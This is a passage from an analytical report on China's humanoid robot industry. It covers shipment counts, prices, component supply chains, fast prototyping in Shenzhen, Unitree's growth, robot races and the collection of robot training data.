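Small companies account for more of the difference between the estimates. IDC attributes about 5,000 robots each to AgiBot and Unitree and about 1,000 each to three other Chinese firms, for a total of about 13,000. It also lists four firms with between 400 and 1,000 robots and six with more than 100, which adds at least 2,200 and possibly over 4,600. Omdia groups many of these smaller makers under "others". An analyst who misses some of them will get a total close to MERICS's.

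The firms also define humanoids differently, so a company's claim to be the largest humanoid maker means little without its definition. IDC includes machines with a head, a torso and two arms on a wheeled base. Unitree's figure excludes wheeled machines, and the company urged others to keep the two types separate. UBTech counts only "full-size" humanoids, those taller than 160 cm that are neither toys nor remote-controlled. By that definition, it ranks first in the world with 1,079 sales in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*.

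Production, shipment and installation are also separate events. Unitree built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025, about 1,000 more than it shipped. A shipped robot may wait in a warehouse before anyone installs it.

Even by the lowest count, China is far ahead of the American makers. IDC found that Figure, Agility Robotics and Apptronik had each shipped only tens of robots, and that Tesla was still testing Optimus internally.

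Chinese firms also lead in quadrupeds, with nearly 70% of world sales, according to industry ministry figures in Global Times' *China has over 400 humanoid robot models, surpassing half of global supply* (2026). The 400 humanoid models in the headline are weaker evidence of China's lead. About 150 Chinese companies make humanoids, but AgiBot and Unitree had about three quarters of the world market in the first half of 2026. That left the others with a few dozen robots each on average, too few to lower production costs.

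### Will China make 100,000 humanoids in 2026?

In October 2026 Wei Wei, an official at China's industry ministry, said the country would produce more than 100,000 humanoid robots that year (高, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). The available counts for January to June are far lower.

| Who counted | What they counted | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
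| Smart Analytics Global | World shipments | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | World shipments | over 22,000 |
| IDC | World shipments | nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance | Shipments by Chinese makers only | over 30,000 |

IDC's figure comes from Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), and the others come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

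Wei also said that production had passed 40,000 by the end of June. This was probably the total to date, since Wei gave it together with the number of models China had developed so far, and as six months' output it would be far above every count in the table. IDC's figures support this reading. They imply about 3,000 humanoids in 2024, which with 18,000 in 2025 and 25,000 in the first half of 2026 makes 46,000 worldwide, nearly all of them Chinese.

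The latest count, by Counterpoint, shows over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, with shops, theme parks and other public places accounting for most of the growth, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). To reach 100,000 for the year, makers would have to ship about 62,000 between October and December, nearly four times as many as in the previous quarter. They could build robots faster than they ship them, but then tens of thousands would sit unsold. A projection of 60,000 for the year, reported by TechNode (2026), looks much more realistic. Even that would be more than three times IDC's total for 2025.

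China's share of the humanoid market also depends on how analysts define it. Koetsier puts it at 95% for the first half of 2026, while TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) puts it at 77.9%, and both figures come from IDC. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure covers robots from Chinese makers and the lower one covers robots delivered within China. If so, Chinese exports made up about 17% of humanoids shipped worldwide, or some 4,000 machines in six months. The TechNode report with the annual projection supports this explanation, since it attributes more than 97% of shipments to Chinese manufacturers.

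### How much cheaper are Chinese humanoids?

MERICS compares Unitree's G1, at about €11,650, with Tesla's Optimus at about €25,800 and Boston Dynamics' Atlas at €120,000 or more. It calls the three comparable, but the G1 is only about 1.3 metres tall. IDC notes that such small two-legged robots sell mostly for entertainment, education and research, where carrying heavy loads matters less. Tesla was not yet selling Optimus in 2025, so its price was an estimate.

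UBTech's full-size humanoids are a closer comparison with Atlas. The company earned 820 million yuan from 1,079 of them, an average of about 760,000 yuan (roughly €90,000) each, though some of that money may have paid for software and installation. The Chinese price advantage still looks much smaller for full-size factory humanoids than for the small ones that universities buy. UBTech's average is about four and a half times the $24,000 average calculated from IDC's totals for all humanoids sold in 2025. Small robots make up most shipments, but a large part of the revenue comes from a few expensive ones.

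Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, calculates that a humanoid becomes worth buying for factory work at 160,000 yuan, because a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and buyers want their money back in two years. MERICS puts the average price of an industrial humanoid in China at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, so prices would have to fall by about half or more.

The broker's calculation assumes that one robot replaces one worker. If the robot works half as fast as a person, as UBTech's founder says humanoids in Chinese factories do, it saves only 40,000 yuan a year and is worth 80,000. Running it for two shifts a day would bring its value back to 160,000 yuan, if it doesn't break down much more often. Speed and reliability therefore matter as much as the price of parts in deciding whether to buy one.

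### Where the parts come from

China has 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid robot components, MERICS reports, citing a Morgan Stanley survey. This figure counts small and dominant suppliers equally, so it is a better measure of the breadth of Chinese supply than of China's control over any one component.

China is strongest in motors. Current in a motor's coils creates a magnetic field that pushes against permanent magnets, and stronger magnets give more turning force for the same weight. This matters a great deal in a humanoid, which has to carry 20 to 30 motors. The strongest magnets in common use contain rare-earth metals, whose supply China dominates. Electric cars need these magnets for their drive motors, and drones need small, light motors with fast electronic control. Chinese factories were therefore making these magnets and motors in quantity before humanoids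 created demand for them. Chinese firms now also sell many kinds of complete actuator.

Reducers are different because cars, phones and drones rarely need such precise gears. Japanese firms built their reducer business by supplying factory arms, and they still lead the market. Humanoids could change that market quickly. Most factory arms have six joints and some simpler ones have four, so the 354,000 industrial robots China installed in 2025 needed roughly two million sets of gears at most. 100,000 humanoids with 20 to 30 joints each would need two to three million. Not every joint requires the most precise type, but orders on that scale would give Chinese gear makers the volume to improve their products and cut their costs.

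China depends most heavily on foreign suppliers for precision screws. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the ball screws that robots use for exact positioning, according to MERICS, which cites an article by a Chinese investment fund. In a ball screw, a nut rides along a threaded shaft on a row of steel balls, so any error in the thread becomes an error in the robot's position. Schaeffler and NSK are among the world's largest makers of bearings, which require similar skill in grinding hard steel. MERICS advises European companies to watch for Chinese firms trying to replace these parts.

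Sensors fall in between. Phones made small cameras and tilt sensors cheap, and self-driving technology did the same for laser scanners. The car maker XPeng uses its cars' sensors and navigation software in its humanoid, Iron. But cars are designed to avoid contact, so the car industry did little to develop the touch sensors that a robot hand needs. China's industry ministry lists touch among the technologies the country is still working on.

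Humanoid makers can rely almost entirely on the car industry for batteries. The car maker GAC uses batteries derived from electric vehicles in its GoMate robot, and Spirit AI does the same in its Xiaomo. If a humanoid carries 2 kilowatt-hours of battery and an electric car carries 60, then 100,000 humanoids would need only as much battery capacity as about 3,300 cars. That order would be too small for any battery maker to build a new type of cell, but robot companies can buy cells that car makers have already made cheap and reliable.

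Western robot makers can buy many of the same parts as Chinese ones, but Chinese robot makers also benefit because some of their suppliers and customers are in the robot business themselves. VerWey warns that component makers elsewhere tend to serve large car companies before small robot companies, whereas XPeng and GAC make both cars and robots.

### China's reliance on Nvidia

Chinese humanoid makers would find the computer the hardest part to replace. A robot that runs a large neural network needs a processor powerful enough to turn camera images into movements without delay, yet small and efficient enough to run on a battery. Nvidia's Jetson modules meet that need. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive the latest one, Jetson Thor. A Chinese news report that MERICS cites put its price at about 25,000 yuan, roughly a quarter of the price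 of a G1.

Most large Chinese robot companies also use Nvidia's software, which may be harder to replace than its chip. Galbot used Nvidia's simulator, Isaac Sim, to create DexGraspNet, a set of simulated hand grasps for training robots. Unitree trains its robots in a related program, Isaac Lab, where they can practise a movement many times without breaking anything. A company that left Nvidia would need a new onboard computer, and would also have to move its simulated robots and training programs to other software and check that the robots still behaved the same way.

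American export controls have so far focused on the chips that train large AI models in data centres. Jetson modules are poorly suited to that work because they move data to and from memory relatively slowly and can't be linked together in large numbers. MERICS warns that Washington may reconsider whether to restrict them as they become more powerful.

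## How do Chinese labs build and test robots so quickly?

A Chinese robot maker can often get a redesigned part within days, while a Western lab may wait weeks. Many Chinese companies also design their own joints, assemble their own machines and sell robots cheap enough to risk breaking. All this speeds up work on a robot's body and movement, but it has done much less to produce robots that can do useful work on their own.

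### From a broken joint to a new one

Suppose a quadruped's knee fails during jumping tests. The motor draws more and more current, but the lower leg no longer follows its commands. An engineer opens the joint and finds a crack in the metal carrier that holds the gears. The engineer thickens the carrier there, checks on screen that it still fits inside the leg and sends the drawing to a machine shop, which cuts the part from a block of metal. Someone then fits the bearings and gears, resets the encoder and runs the knee on a test bench before putting it back on the robot. They repeat the process if the knee breaks again.

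Most of these steps take about as long in Boston or Zurich as in Shenzhen, but getting parts is much faster in Shenzhen. *Robotics Ecosystems, from Shenzhen to SF*, by Qiuyu Chen, describes a trip to China by a roboticist who works in San Francisco. Almost everything for a prototype was within 30 miles, and one round of changes might take "a few days". When Chen mentioned an actuator supplier to a friend in the business, the supplier turned out to be next door. At that distance, an engineer can take a broken part to the shop and ask whether a slightly different shape would be easier to cut. A university lab in the United States or Europe may have to get a quote, wait for the purchasing office to approve it, and then wait for delivery.

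The table shows how much this could matter over a year of 250 working days. The Shenzhen total follows Chen's estimate. The 17-day wait in the Western lab is an assumption, and real waits vary widely.

| Working days | Shenzhen | Western lab |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault and redraw the part | 1 | 1 |
| Make and deliver the part | 2 | 17 |
| Fit it | 1 | 1 |
| Test it | 1 | 1 |
| Whole cycle | 5 | 20 |
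| Designs tried in a year | 50 | 12 |

The fourfold advantage shrinks if the tests are long. If each design needs an extra 20 days of endurance testing, the cycles last 25 and 40 days, and the labs try 10 and 6 designs a year, respectively.

A Western lab can also order several versions at once. If it orders four, and spends one day drawing, one day fitting and one day testing each, a cycle takes 29 days and the lab tries about 34 designs a year. But it has to choose all four before it sees any fail, while the Shenzhen lab can learn from each failure before drawing the next version. For simple parts, a lab with its own milling machine or 3D printer can avoid the wait. Precision gears are more difficult to make in-house because they need hardening and grinding on equipment that few labs own.

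### Own designs, hand assembly and cheap robots

Robot companies have nearby suppliers partly because of China's car, phone and drone industries, but they have also chosen to develop more parts themselves. Unitree develops its own motors, reducers, hands and laser scanners. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* credits this with faster product changes and lower costs. The parts of a joint depend on each other. For example, a motor with more turning force needs less gearing, which changes the joint's size, weight and control settings. A company that buys complete actuators has to accept the trade-offs in the supplier's design or persuade the supplier to change them.

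EngineAI, a Shenzhen humanoid maker, designs its own joints, pays other firms to make the components and assembles the robots itself, according to Paul Triolo in Tech Buzz China's *On the Ground in China’s Humanoid Robotics Moment*. Engineers make up about three quarters of its staff, and about 200 people work on its assembly lines. Because both groups work for the same company, a designer can quickly find out that a joint is hard to assemble. EngineAI has its own robot hands but also uses other firms' hands where they suit the job better, so it can upgrade the hands without redesigning the robot.

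Much of the assembly in these factories is manual. Josef Chen (2026), in *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, saw one or two new automated lines in the building where Unitree makes its actuators. On the rest of the floor, people were winding copper wire onto motor cores with old-fashioned machines. Unitree made almost 32,000 robots in 2025, most of them quadrupeds, and its machinery had a book value of about $1.7 million at the end of that year. That is roughly $50 of machinery per robot, although book value falls as machines age and excludes machinery owned by suppliers.

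Hand assembly suits a company that changes its designs often, because a worker can switch to a new winding pattern after some instruction, while an automated line may need new tooling. But hand-built motors can vary more from one to the next. Josef Chen's conclusion that Western companies will build the machines that make robots may still prove right for mass production.

Low prices also make it easier to risk damaging a robot during testing. A legged robot that learns by trial and error will fall, and a lab with one very expensive machine will try hard to prevent that. A lab that can afford a second robot can keep working while the first is repaired. Triolo pushed and kicked EngineAI's smaller robot from all sides, and it adjusted its feet and stayed upright. The company's entry-level model costs 88,000 yuan, or about $12,000.

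EngineAI has also shortened the time it takes to teach a robot new movements. This used to depend on motion capture, in which studio cameras record a performer. Now a model can estimate the movement from ordinary video. Software then adapts it to the robot's body, whose limb lengths and joint limits differ from a person's, and the robot's controller trains on the result. A cartwheel took less than ten hours of computing time, according to Rui Ma's *China's Humanoid Robots Aren’t Ready* (2026). This process doesn't require nearby suppliers, so Western labs can work just as fast if they have the computers.

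### Unitree's path from student project to mass production

Wang Xingxing built a quadruped called XDog while studying for a master's degree in mechanical engineering at Shanghai University. It used a cheap type of motor in which the magnets sit on an outer shell that spins around the coils, according to his ICRA 2024 conference biography, *Xingxing Wang*. The wide shell gives more turning force for the motor's weight, so the leg needs less gearing. After XDog attracted press coverage, Wang left DJI and founded Unitree in August 2016 with about $12,000 in competition prize money and roughly $300,000 from a private investor. Co-founder Chen Li had been his classmate at Shanghai University, and mechanical director Yang Zhiyu came from Zhejiang University, according to The Wire China (2025).

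The Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the Cheetah, an electric running quadruped, before Unitree existed. Unitree's managers therefore made a doubtful claim when they said, at an online investor event before the company's stock market listing, that it had been the first to use electric motors in high-performance general-purpose robots (郑, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). Wang's more distinctive achievement was turning such machines into products that people could order.

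Humanoids became a serious business for Unitree only recently, according to its accounts. The revenue figures come from *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026), and the gross margins come from 郑. Gross margin is the share of the price left after paying for parts and production.

| Unitree | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped revenue (million yuan) | 119 | 231 | 698 |
| Humanoid revenue (million yuan) | 3 | 107 | 868 |
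| Quadruped gross margin | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Humanoid gross margin | 88% | 69% | 63% |

Unitree's cheapest quadruped, the Go2 Air, now costs less than 10,000 yuan. Its G1 humanoid starts at 85,000 yuan and the newer R1 Air at 29,900 (about $4,300), according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. Prices have fallen partly because Unitree now sells smaller machines. Its first humanoid, the H1 of 2023, was full-size, and the G1 is much shorter.

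Most buyers also pay more than the starting price. Unitree's revenue of 868 million yuan from about 5,500 humanoids averages 158,000 yuan each, nearly twice the G1's list price of 85,000 yuan. CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) gives a similar average, 167,600 yuan, for the first nine months of 2025. A lab that budgets only the list price may therefore not get the version it needs.

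At a gross margin of 63%, Unitree spent only about 58,000 yuan to make the average humanoid. The company is not selling below production cost to win customers, and it could cut prices further, though the margin also has to pay for research.

Demand for Unitree's robots comes mostly from universities and government-backed projects, according to The Standard's *What is Unitree*. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) describes how Unitree ships early, accepts imperfections and improves the product with experience from customers. Researchers tolerate this more readily than a factory manager would, because they want to program the robot themselves and don't need it to be able to do a job already.

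The approach has worked better for robots' bodies than for their intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Wang said in August 2026 that robotics' breakthrough would take at least two to three years and perhaps ten. A year earlier, Wang had expected it within five years. Nearly half the money from the listing will go into developing the robots' "brain".

### Professors who found companies

Galbot has closer university ties than Unitree. Wang He, an assistant professor at Peking University, founded the company in 2023 while keeping the university post. That year Wang's university group presented DexGraspNet, a dataset of 1.32 million grasps of 5,355 objects, at the ICRA conference.

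The group used a simulated copy of the Shadow Hand, a British robot hand with five fingers. A program placed the hand near an object and adjusted the hand's position and finger angles step by step until the fingers pressed on the surface without passing through it and their forces balanced. The researchers then tested the grasps in an Nvidia simulator and kept those that held. A physical hand making one grasp every ten seconds would need five months of nonstop work to perform as many grasps. But simulators only approximate friction and soft materials, so some grasps will fail on real objects.

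A founder who stays at the university can recruit students who already know the method, and the company can give the university group robots and computers it couldn't otherwise afford. The equipment may be the larger benefit. White found that even Tsinghua lacks the computing power for deep experimental work and relies on partnerships with companies. But a professor whose company needs sales may steer students towards work that helps the next product.

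In April 2026, Ma attended a robotics fair in Shenzhen where many of the firms came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences or affiliated labs. An investor told Ma that many such labs have spent ten years or more on very narrow problems. Some of the speed that visitors notice in young companies therefore depends on earlier, slow academic work.

### The Beijing half-marathon

Since 2025, organisers in Beijing have held a half-marathon for humanoid robots alongside one for people. The race puts heavy demands on the robots' joints and cooling. A motor's turning force rises in proportion to its current, but the heat in its coils rises with the square of the current, so 20% more force produces 44% more heat. A robot that runs well for a minute can overheat, drain its battery or shake a screw loose over 21 kilometres.

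In the first race, one robot fell at the start, another lost its head, and only four of 21 finished within the four-hour limit, according to Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025). Two more finished later, which is why some reports give the total as six. The course had nine-degree slopes, gravel and grass, and teams could change batteries or bring in backup robots, with a ten-minute penalty, TechNode (2025) reported. The winner, Tiangong Ultra from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, needed three battery changes and took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, averaging a slow jogging pace of 7.9 kilometres an hour.

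In April 2026 a robot called Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, won the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of 25 kilometres an hour. According to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), an Honor engineer credited the robot's long legs, about 95 centimetres, and a liquid-cooling system that the company had largely developed itself. Honor had adapted cooling technology from its phones. Its robot team was about a year old but had more than 200 people, according to Leci Zhang's *Chinese technology enterprise HONOR (荣耀) robot "Lightning" wins Yizhuang Half Marathon* (2026).

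A remotely controlled Honor robot crossed the line sooner, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. But Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* explains that the rules multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, which made the robot's adjusted time 57 minutes and 59 seconds. The rule rewards teams for working on autonomy, even if autonomy makes their robots a little slower.

Winning times exaggerate the progress of the average team. The 2026 race attracted more than 300 robots, and the best of 300 will usually beat the best of 21 even if the typical robot is no better. The finishing rate, which depends less on the number of entrants, improved from 29% of robots in 2025, counting the late finishers, to 46% of teams (47 of 102) in 2026. More than half the teams still failed to complete a course they knew in advance.

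Only about 40% of the 2026 entries steered themselves. White notes that the robots also had their own rehearsed route, with support crews following behind. The race shows little about how a robot would cope with an unfamiliar street, and it doesn't test hands.

### The World Humanoid Robot Games

The World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing, cover more skills. They grew from 280 teams and 26 events in 2025 to 666 teams and 51 events in August 2026, according to Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). The table gives the best results from both years, with average speeds calculated from the times.

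| Event | 2025 | 2026 | Average speed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 10.5 m/s |
| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 10.6 m/s |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | |

The robots ran the 1,500 metres at the same pace as the 400 metres. Human runners slow down over the longer distance because their muscles tire, but a robot can hold its speed until its motors overheat or its battery runs low. Comparisons with human world records therefore mean little, and Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out that the robots also competed under their own rules and conditions.

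Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in both years, so it gives a rare view of how one lab improved one machine. *Autonomous athletes* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that the Beijing centre strengthened the robot's joints, lightened its frame and made its body more streamlined. It also replaced software that followed the lane markings with software that locates the robot on a stored map. Because the centre made all these changes between one Games and the next, the times alone can't show which helped most.

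A robot built for racing can lack abilities that races don't measure, such as stopping, which any robot that works near people must be able to do. AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) reported that the sprinters had trouble braking and slammed into a thick mat a few metres past the finish. A photograph in Novak's *The Best Robot Fails From the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) shows that one hit the barrier and caught fire.

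The robots also struggled in the relay. Team Tiangong won the 4 × 100 metres in 4 minutes and 11 seconds, about 63 seconds per leg, even though its best sprinter runs 100 metres in less than nine seconds. It was the only team to complete the race and reach the final. A team member said that handing over the baton was among the hardest parts, because large robots on a track 2.1 metres wide could easily collide if they followed fixed paths at speed.

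The 21 events based on real jobs come closer to useful work. In some, robots had to keep working for 20 to 30 minutes. In the home event, robots tidied objects, handled clothes and had to return to an interrupted task after a new instruction. Galbot's robots won the home, restaurant and retail events. Another contest required the robot to connect a cable, which tests vision, alignment and force control together. Over 40% of the events at the Games required full autonomy, according to Huawei, a sponsor of the technology.

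These events would be better evidence of progress if the organisers repeated the same tasks every year and published how often each robot succeeded, how long it took and how often a person stepped in. Medals show only which robots did best on the day. Yu Chao, who runs the start-up Lumos Robotics, told AsiaOne that "simply running and jumping does not improve efficiency", and that the machines will have real value only when they can work where customers need them.

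### How far to trust the visitors

Many accounts of fast Chinese labs come from people who spent a few hours at each company. White visited more than a dozen organisations in eight days and thanked the companies for their hospitality. Ma's firm, Tech Buzz China, runs tours of Chinese companies, where guests heard much of their information in confidence. Unitree banned photographs on its factory floor. Hosts choose what to show, visitors seldom go to failing firms, and a short tour doesn't give visitors time to follow a part from first drawing to final test.

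The accounts are more credible where they are unflattering to the hosts. Ma was impressed by the robots' balance but not convinced that they could do useful work in a home. Engineers at Unitree, Galbot and Galaxea, another start-up, told White that current vision-language-action models are not good enough for general object handling. Triolo found that some companies sell humanoids to factories that their own investors own or operate, so sales are weaker evidence of success than they look.

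White also doubts that long hours explain the speed. Researchers at the Chinese AI labs White visited often arrived at 10 or 11 in the morning and left at 7 in the evening. Most of these labs work on language models, though, so robot companies may keep different hours.

In Qiuyu Chen's account, China is not faster at everything. Chen writes that many Chinese companies effectively wait for the next round of government policy before setting their priorities for the year, while American start-ups have more room to try ideas, fail and look for a product that works. Ma, who reaches a similar view by looking at financing, notes that much of the money in Chinese robotics comes from public funds whose managers are under pressure not to lose it, so companies have to find paying customers early. A senior executive at a Chinese humanoid maker told Triolo that American investors will wait three or four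 years for a return, while Chinese ones push for a stock market listing as soon as possible.

One exception is Unitree's GD01, a half-ton machine that has a cockpit and walks on two legs or four. Wang Xingxing decided to build a bigger boxing robot after watching a mixed martial arts fight, and then one that could carry a person. In *The Robots Cometh*, Wang shows the machine to Campbell (2026). But Unitree was already profitable, and a younger company with impatient investors would find such a project harder to justify.

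Qiuyu Chen's two observations are compatible because one concerns choosing what to build and the other concerns developing it. A Shenzhen company may wait months for a policy signal before deciding what kind of robot to build, then redesign the robot's knee every week. An American lab may start on an unusual idea immediately, then spend most of the following year waiting for parts.

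## Does putting more robots to work produce better robot software?

Some analysts expect China's lead in robot numbers to turn into a lead in robot intelligence. Sunny Cheung describes a loop in *The Deployment Gap*, an essay for the Wilson Center. Robots at work produce data, which improve the models that control them. Better robots are less risky to buy, so more buyers put them to work. Cheung and Nathanael Cheng go further in an article for The Wire China, where they cite the two million robots in Chinese factories and then call every installed robot a "training instrument". Networked robots could also pool what each has learned, as Hannas and colleagues point out, so the loop should speed up as it grows.

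Experiments support the claim that more data make better models, but hardly any of their data came from robots doing paid work. Instead, people steered robots through the tasks or did the tasks themselves with cameras and handheld tools. A country can collect data this way without leading the world in robot sales.

### How a robot model is trained

Training usually starts with a person demonstrating a task. In teleoperation, a trainer wears a headset and holds controllers, and the robot copies the trainer's movements. A computer stores the camera images, joint angles and grip force, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. A person or another AI model then adds a description of the task. Each recording becomes a training example that pairs the images and description with the arm's movements.

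Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which can already recognize a towel because it was trained on pictures and text, and attach a second network that produces movements. During pretraining, the combined model processes a huge and varied set of recordings. It predicts the next short stretch of movement in each, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the error.

Predicting an average movement can go badly wrong. If half the trainers moved a cup to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, the average path runs straight into it. Many models avoid this with a method called flow matching. The training program mixes a recorded movement with random noise:

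mixture = τ × movement + (1 − τ) × noise

Here τ is between 0 and 1. The network takes the mixture as input and predicts the movement minus the noise, which is the direction from the noise to the movement. On the robot, the model starts with pure noise and turns it into a movement in a few short steps, each in the direction it predicts. Different noise can lead to different movements, so the robot goes left or right but not down the middle.

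*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi, describes a model pretrained on over 100,000 hours of recordings that people made with handheld grippers. Xiaomi then trained the model on about 10,000 more hours, mostly from real robots, so that it could control robot arms and follow the kind of instructions people normally give. For a new job, such as loading laundry or refilling a printer, it fine-tuned the model on an average of nine hours of recordings.

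The last step is a trial on a real robot. Good predictions on stored recordings don't guarantee success, because a small early error can put the hand somewhere that no recording covers, which makes the next prediction worse. Xiaomi tried each new job ten times, too few to measure its success rate precisely. A robot that succeeds in seven of ten trials could have a true success rate from about 40% to 90%.

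### Why robot data are scarce

Language models learned from text that people had written for other reasons, but nobody had a similar reason to record the joint angles and forces involved in everyday work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, estimates that a general robot model needs about 10 million hours of real data (Stan, 2026, *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI*). Stan puts the world's supply of good data at between 100,000 and 1 million hours, and Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) puts it at 500,000.

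None of these figures is reliable. Nobody has built a general robot model, so nobody knows how much data one needs. The supply depends on what counts as good data. For example, Maniformer, an AgiBot subsidiary, says it has over a million hours of recordings made without robots.

By a rough calculation, teleoperating 100 robots could supply about 80,000 hours of accepted recordings a year. This assumes that each robot works one eight-hour shift 250 days a year and records for only half that time, because trainers also have to put objects back, rest and wait for repairs. It also assumes that reviewers accept 80% of the recordings.

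| 100 teleoperated robots | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Time with a trainer (100 × 8 × 250) | 200,000 |
| Time spent recording (half) | 100,000 |
| Usable recordings (80%) | 80,000 |

One such centre would need 125 years to record 10 million hours, but 70 of them would need less than two. A second shift would double the output. Actual output may be lower. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center has more than 150 robots at its data collection site but had delivered only about 30,000 hours to outside clients by September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*. The centre also records data for its own Tiangong robots.

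Simulation is much cheaper and works well for walking, but skill at handling objects in a simulator may not carry over to a real robot. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a model called LingBot-VLA succeeded in about 87% of simulated trials with varied backgrounds and lighting, but in 17% of trials on physical robots. The physical tasks were different and probably harder, which probably accounts for some of the gap, but a high score in a simulator is still weak evidence of real skill.

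Another substitute is to record people. A worker can do a task with a handheld gripper that tracks its own path, or wear a camera that films both hands. Chinese companies recruit such workers for around 20 yuan ($3) an hour. At that rate, 10 million hours would cost about $30 million in wages. At an assumed American wage of $20 an hour, they would cost $200 million, which a large AI company could still afford. American companies have also hired people in developing countries to do this work, according to the news site Rest of World. Low wages therefore give China an advantage, but American companies can partly match it.

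The Chinese online retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of recordings in two years with the city government of Suqian. If each person recorded six hours a day on 250 days a year, that would take about 3,300 people, far fewer than the 600,000 employees and outside workers the company eventually hopes to involve. Getting varied recordings may be harder than getting enough hours. Gao Bo, who lives in Shandong province, earns 20 yuan an hour by filming housework for six hours a day, and told Rest of World that the apartment is now spotless. A model probably learns very little from repeated recordings of someone wiping the same clean table.

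### China's robot training centres

China had more than 70 robot training centres running in 18 provincial-level regions at the end of June 2026, and another 46 planned or under construction, according to Yicai Global's *China Has Over 70 Embodied AI Training Centers, Report Says*. Six months earlier, only 24 state-backed centres were in full operation, according to eWeek's *China Opens 'Robot Schools' to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks*. The two counts may define a centre differently, but the growth is still rapid.

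About 86% of the centres have areas for factory work, and moving and sorting goods is the most common type of training there. About 30% have areas for medical rehabilitation and 25% for emergencies.

The robot maker Leju and the district government built the largest centre, in Beijing's Shijingshan district. *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (Hou, 2026) reports that it has nearly 200 trainers for 100 humanoids. The robots practise in 16 full-scale copies of workplaces and homes, where they take medicine bottles from cabinets, sort parcels and leaf through files. Trainers sometimes change the lighting or put an obstacle in front of a cup, and they keep some recordings of failures. New trainers can work alone after a day or two.

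*AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that a smaller centre in Wuhan produces over 20,000 usable records a day with 40 trainers. That is over 500 per trainer, or about one a minute over an eight-hour day, so most records must show single actions, such as picking up a bottle, rather than whole jobs.

Robot makers told Yicai Global that the quality of the data they buy is uneven. Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robotics company Unbounded Dynamics, said training centres lack the complexity of real factories and shops. As a result, several companies now collect their own data.

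Sharing data could save companies a lot of duplicated work. In Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026), Zhang Haiwei, founder of a Hangzhou robot firm, says that data for a single application used to cost a company tens of millions of yuan, and that a shared site now provides everything in one place. But MERICS finds that datasets are hard to share because companies use different robots and software. In late summer 2026, seven companies asked China's data regulator for common standards and public data infrastructure, and ten days later it promised standards. More than 40 organisations had already drafted an industry standard for data quality, due to take effect on 1 November.

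### Can one robot learn from another's data?

Robots differ in their number of joints, arm length and camera position, so joint angles from one machine may be useless on another. Xiaomi's researchers partly solved this problem by describing each movement relative to the gripper, so that "ten centimetres forward" means the same thing on any arm.

The tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that data still transfer best between similar robots. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 model succeeded in 14% of trials on the Galaxea R1 Pro, which had supplied much of its pretraining data, but in only 3% to 6% on three other robots. China's humanoids come from many companies with different designs, so their combined data are probably less useful for training than data from the same number of identical robots.

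Researchers can also combine open datasets from several countries.

| Open dataset | Main source | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World | AgiBot, China | Over 1 million recordings, about 3,000 hours, from some 100 robots |
| RoboMIND | Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | About 107,000 recordings from four types of robot |
| Open X-Embodiment | Google DeepMind and partner institutions | Over 1 million recordings from 22 types of robot |
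| DROID | Universities in North America, Asia and Europe | 76,000 recordings, 350 hours, from 564 scenes |
| Ego4D | Meta and universities in several countries | About 3,670 hours of first-person human video |

AgiBot World covers 217 tasks in homes, shops, restaurants, offices and factories. *RotVLA* (2026) trained a model on AgiBot World, RoboMIND, Open X-Embodiment and another robot dataset. Using 40% of the robot data raised the model's scores on two simulated tests by about 3% and 7%. Using all of it raised them further, and so did adding Ego4D.

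A Western lab can therefore benefit from recordings that Chinese trainers made. But companies keep far larger collections private. Xiaomi's has more than 30 times as many hours as AgiBot World.

### How much more data helps

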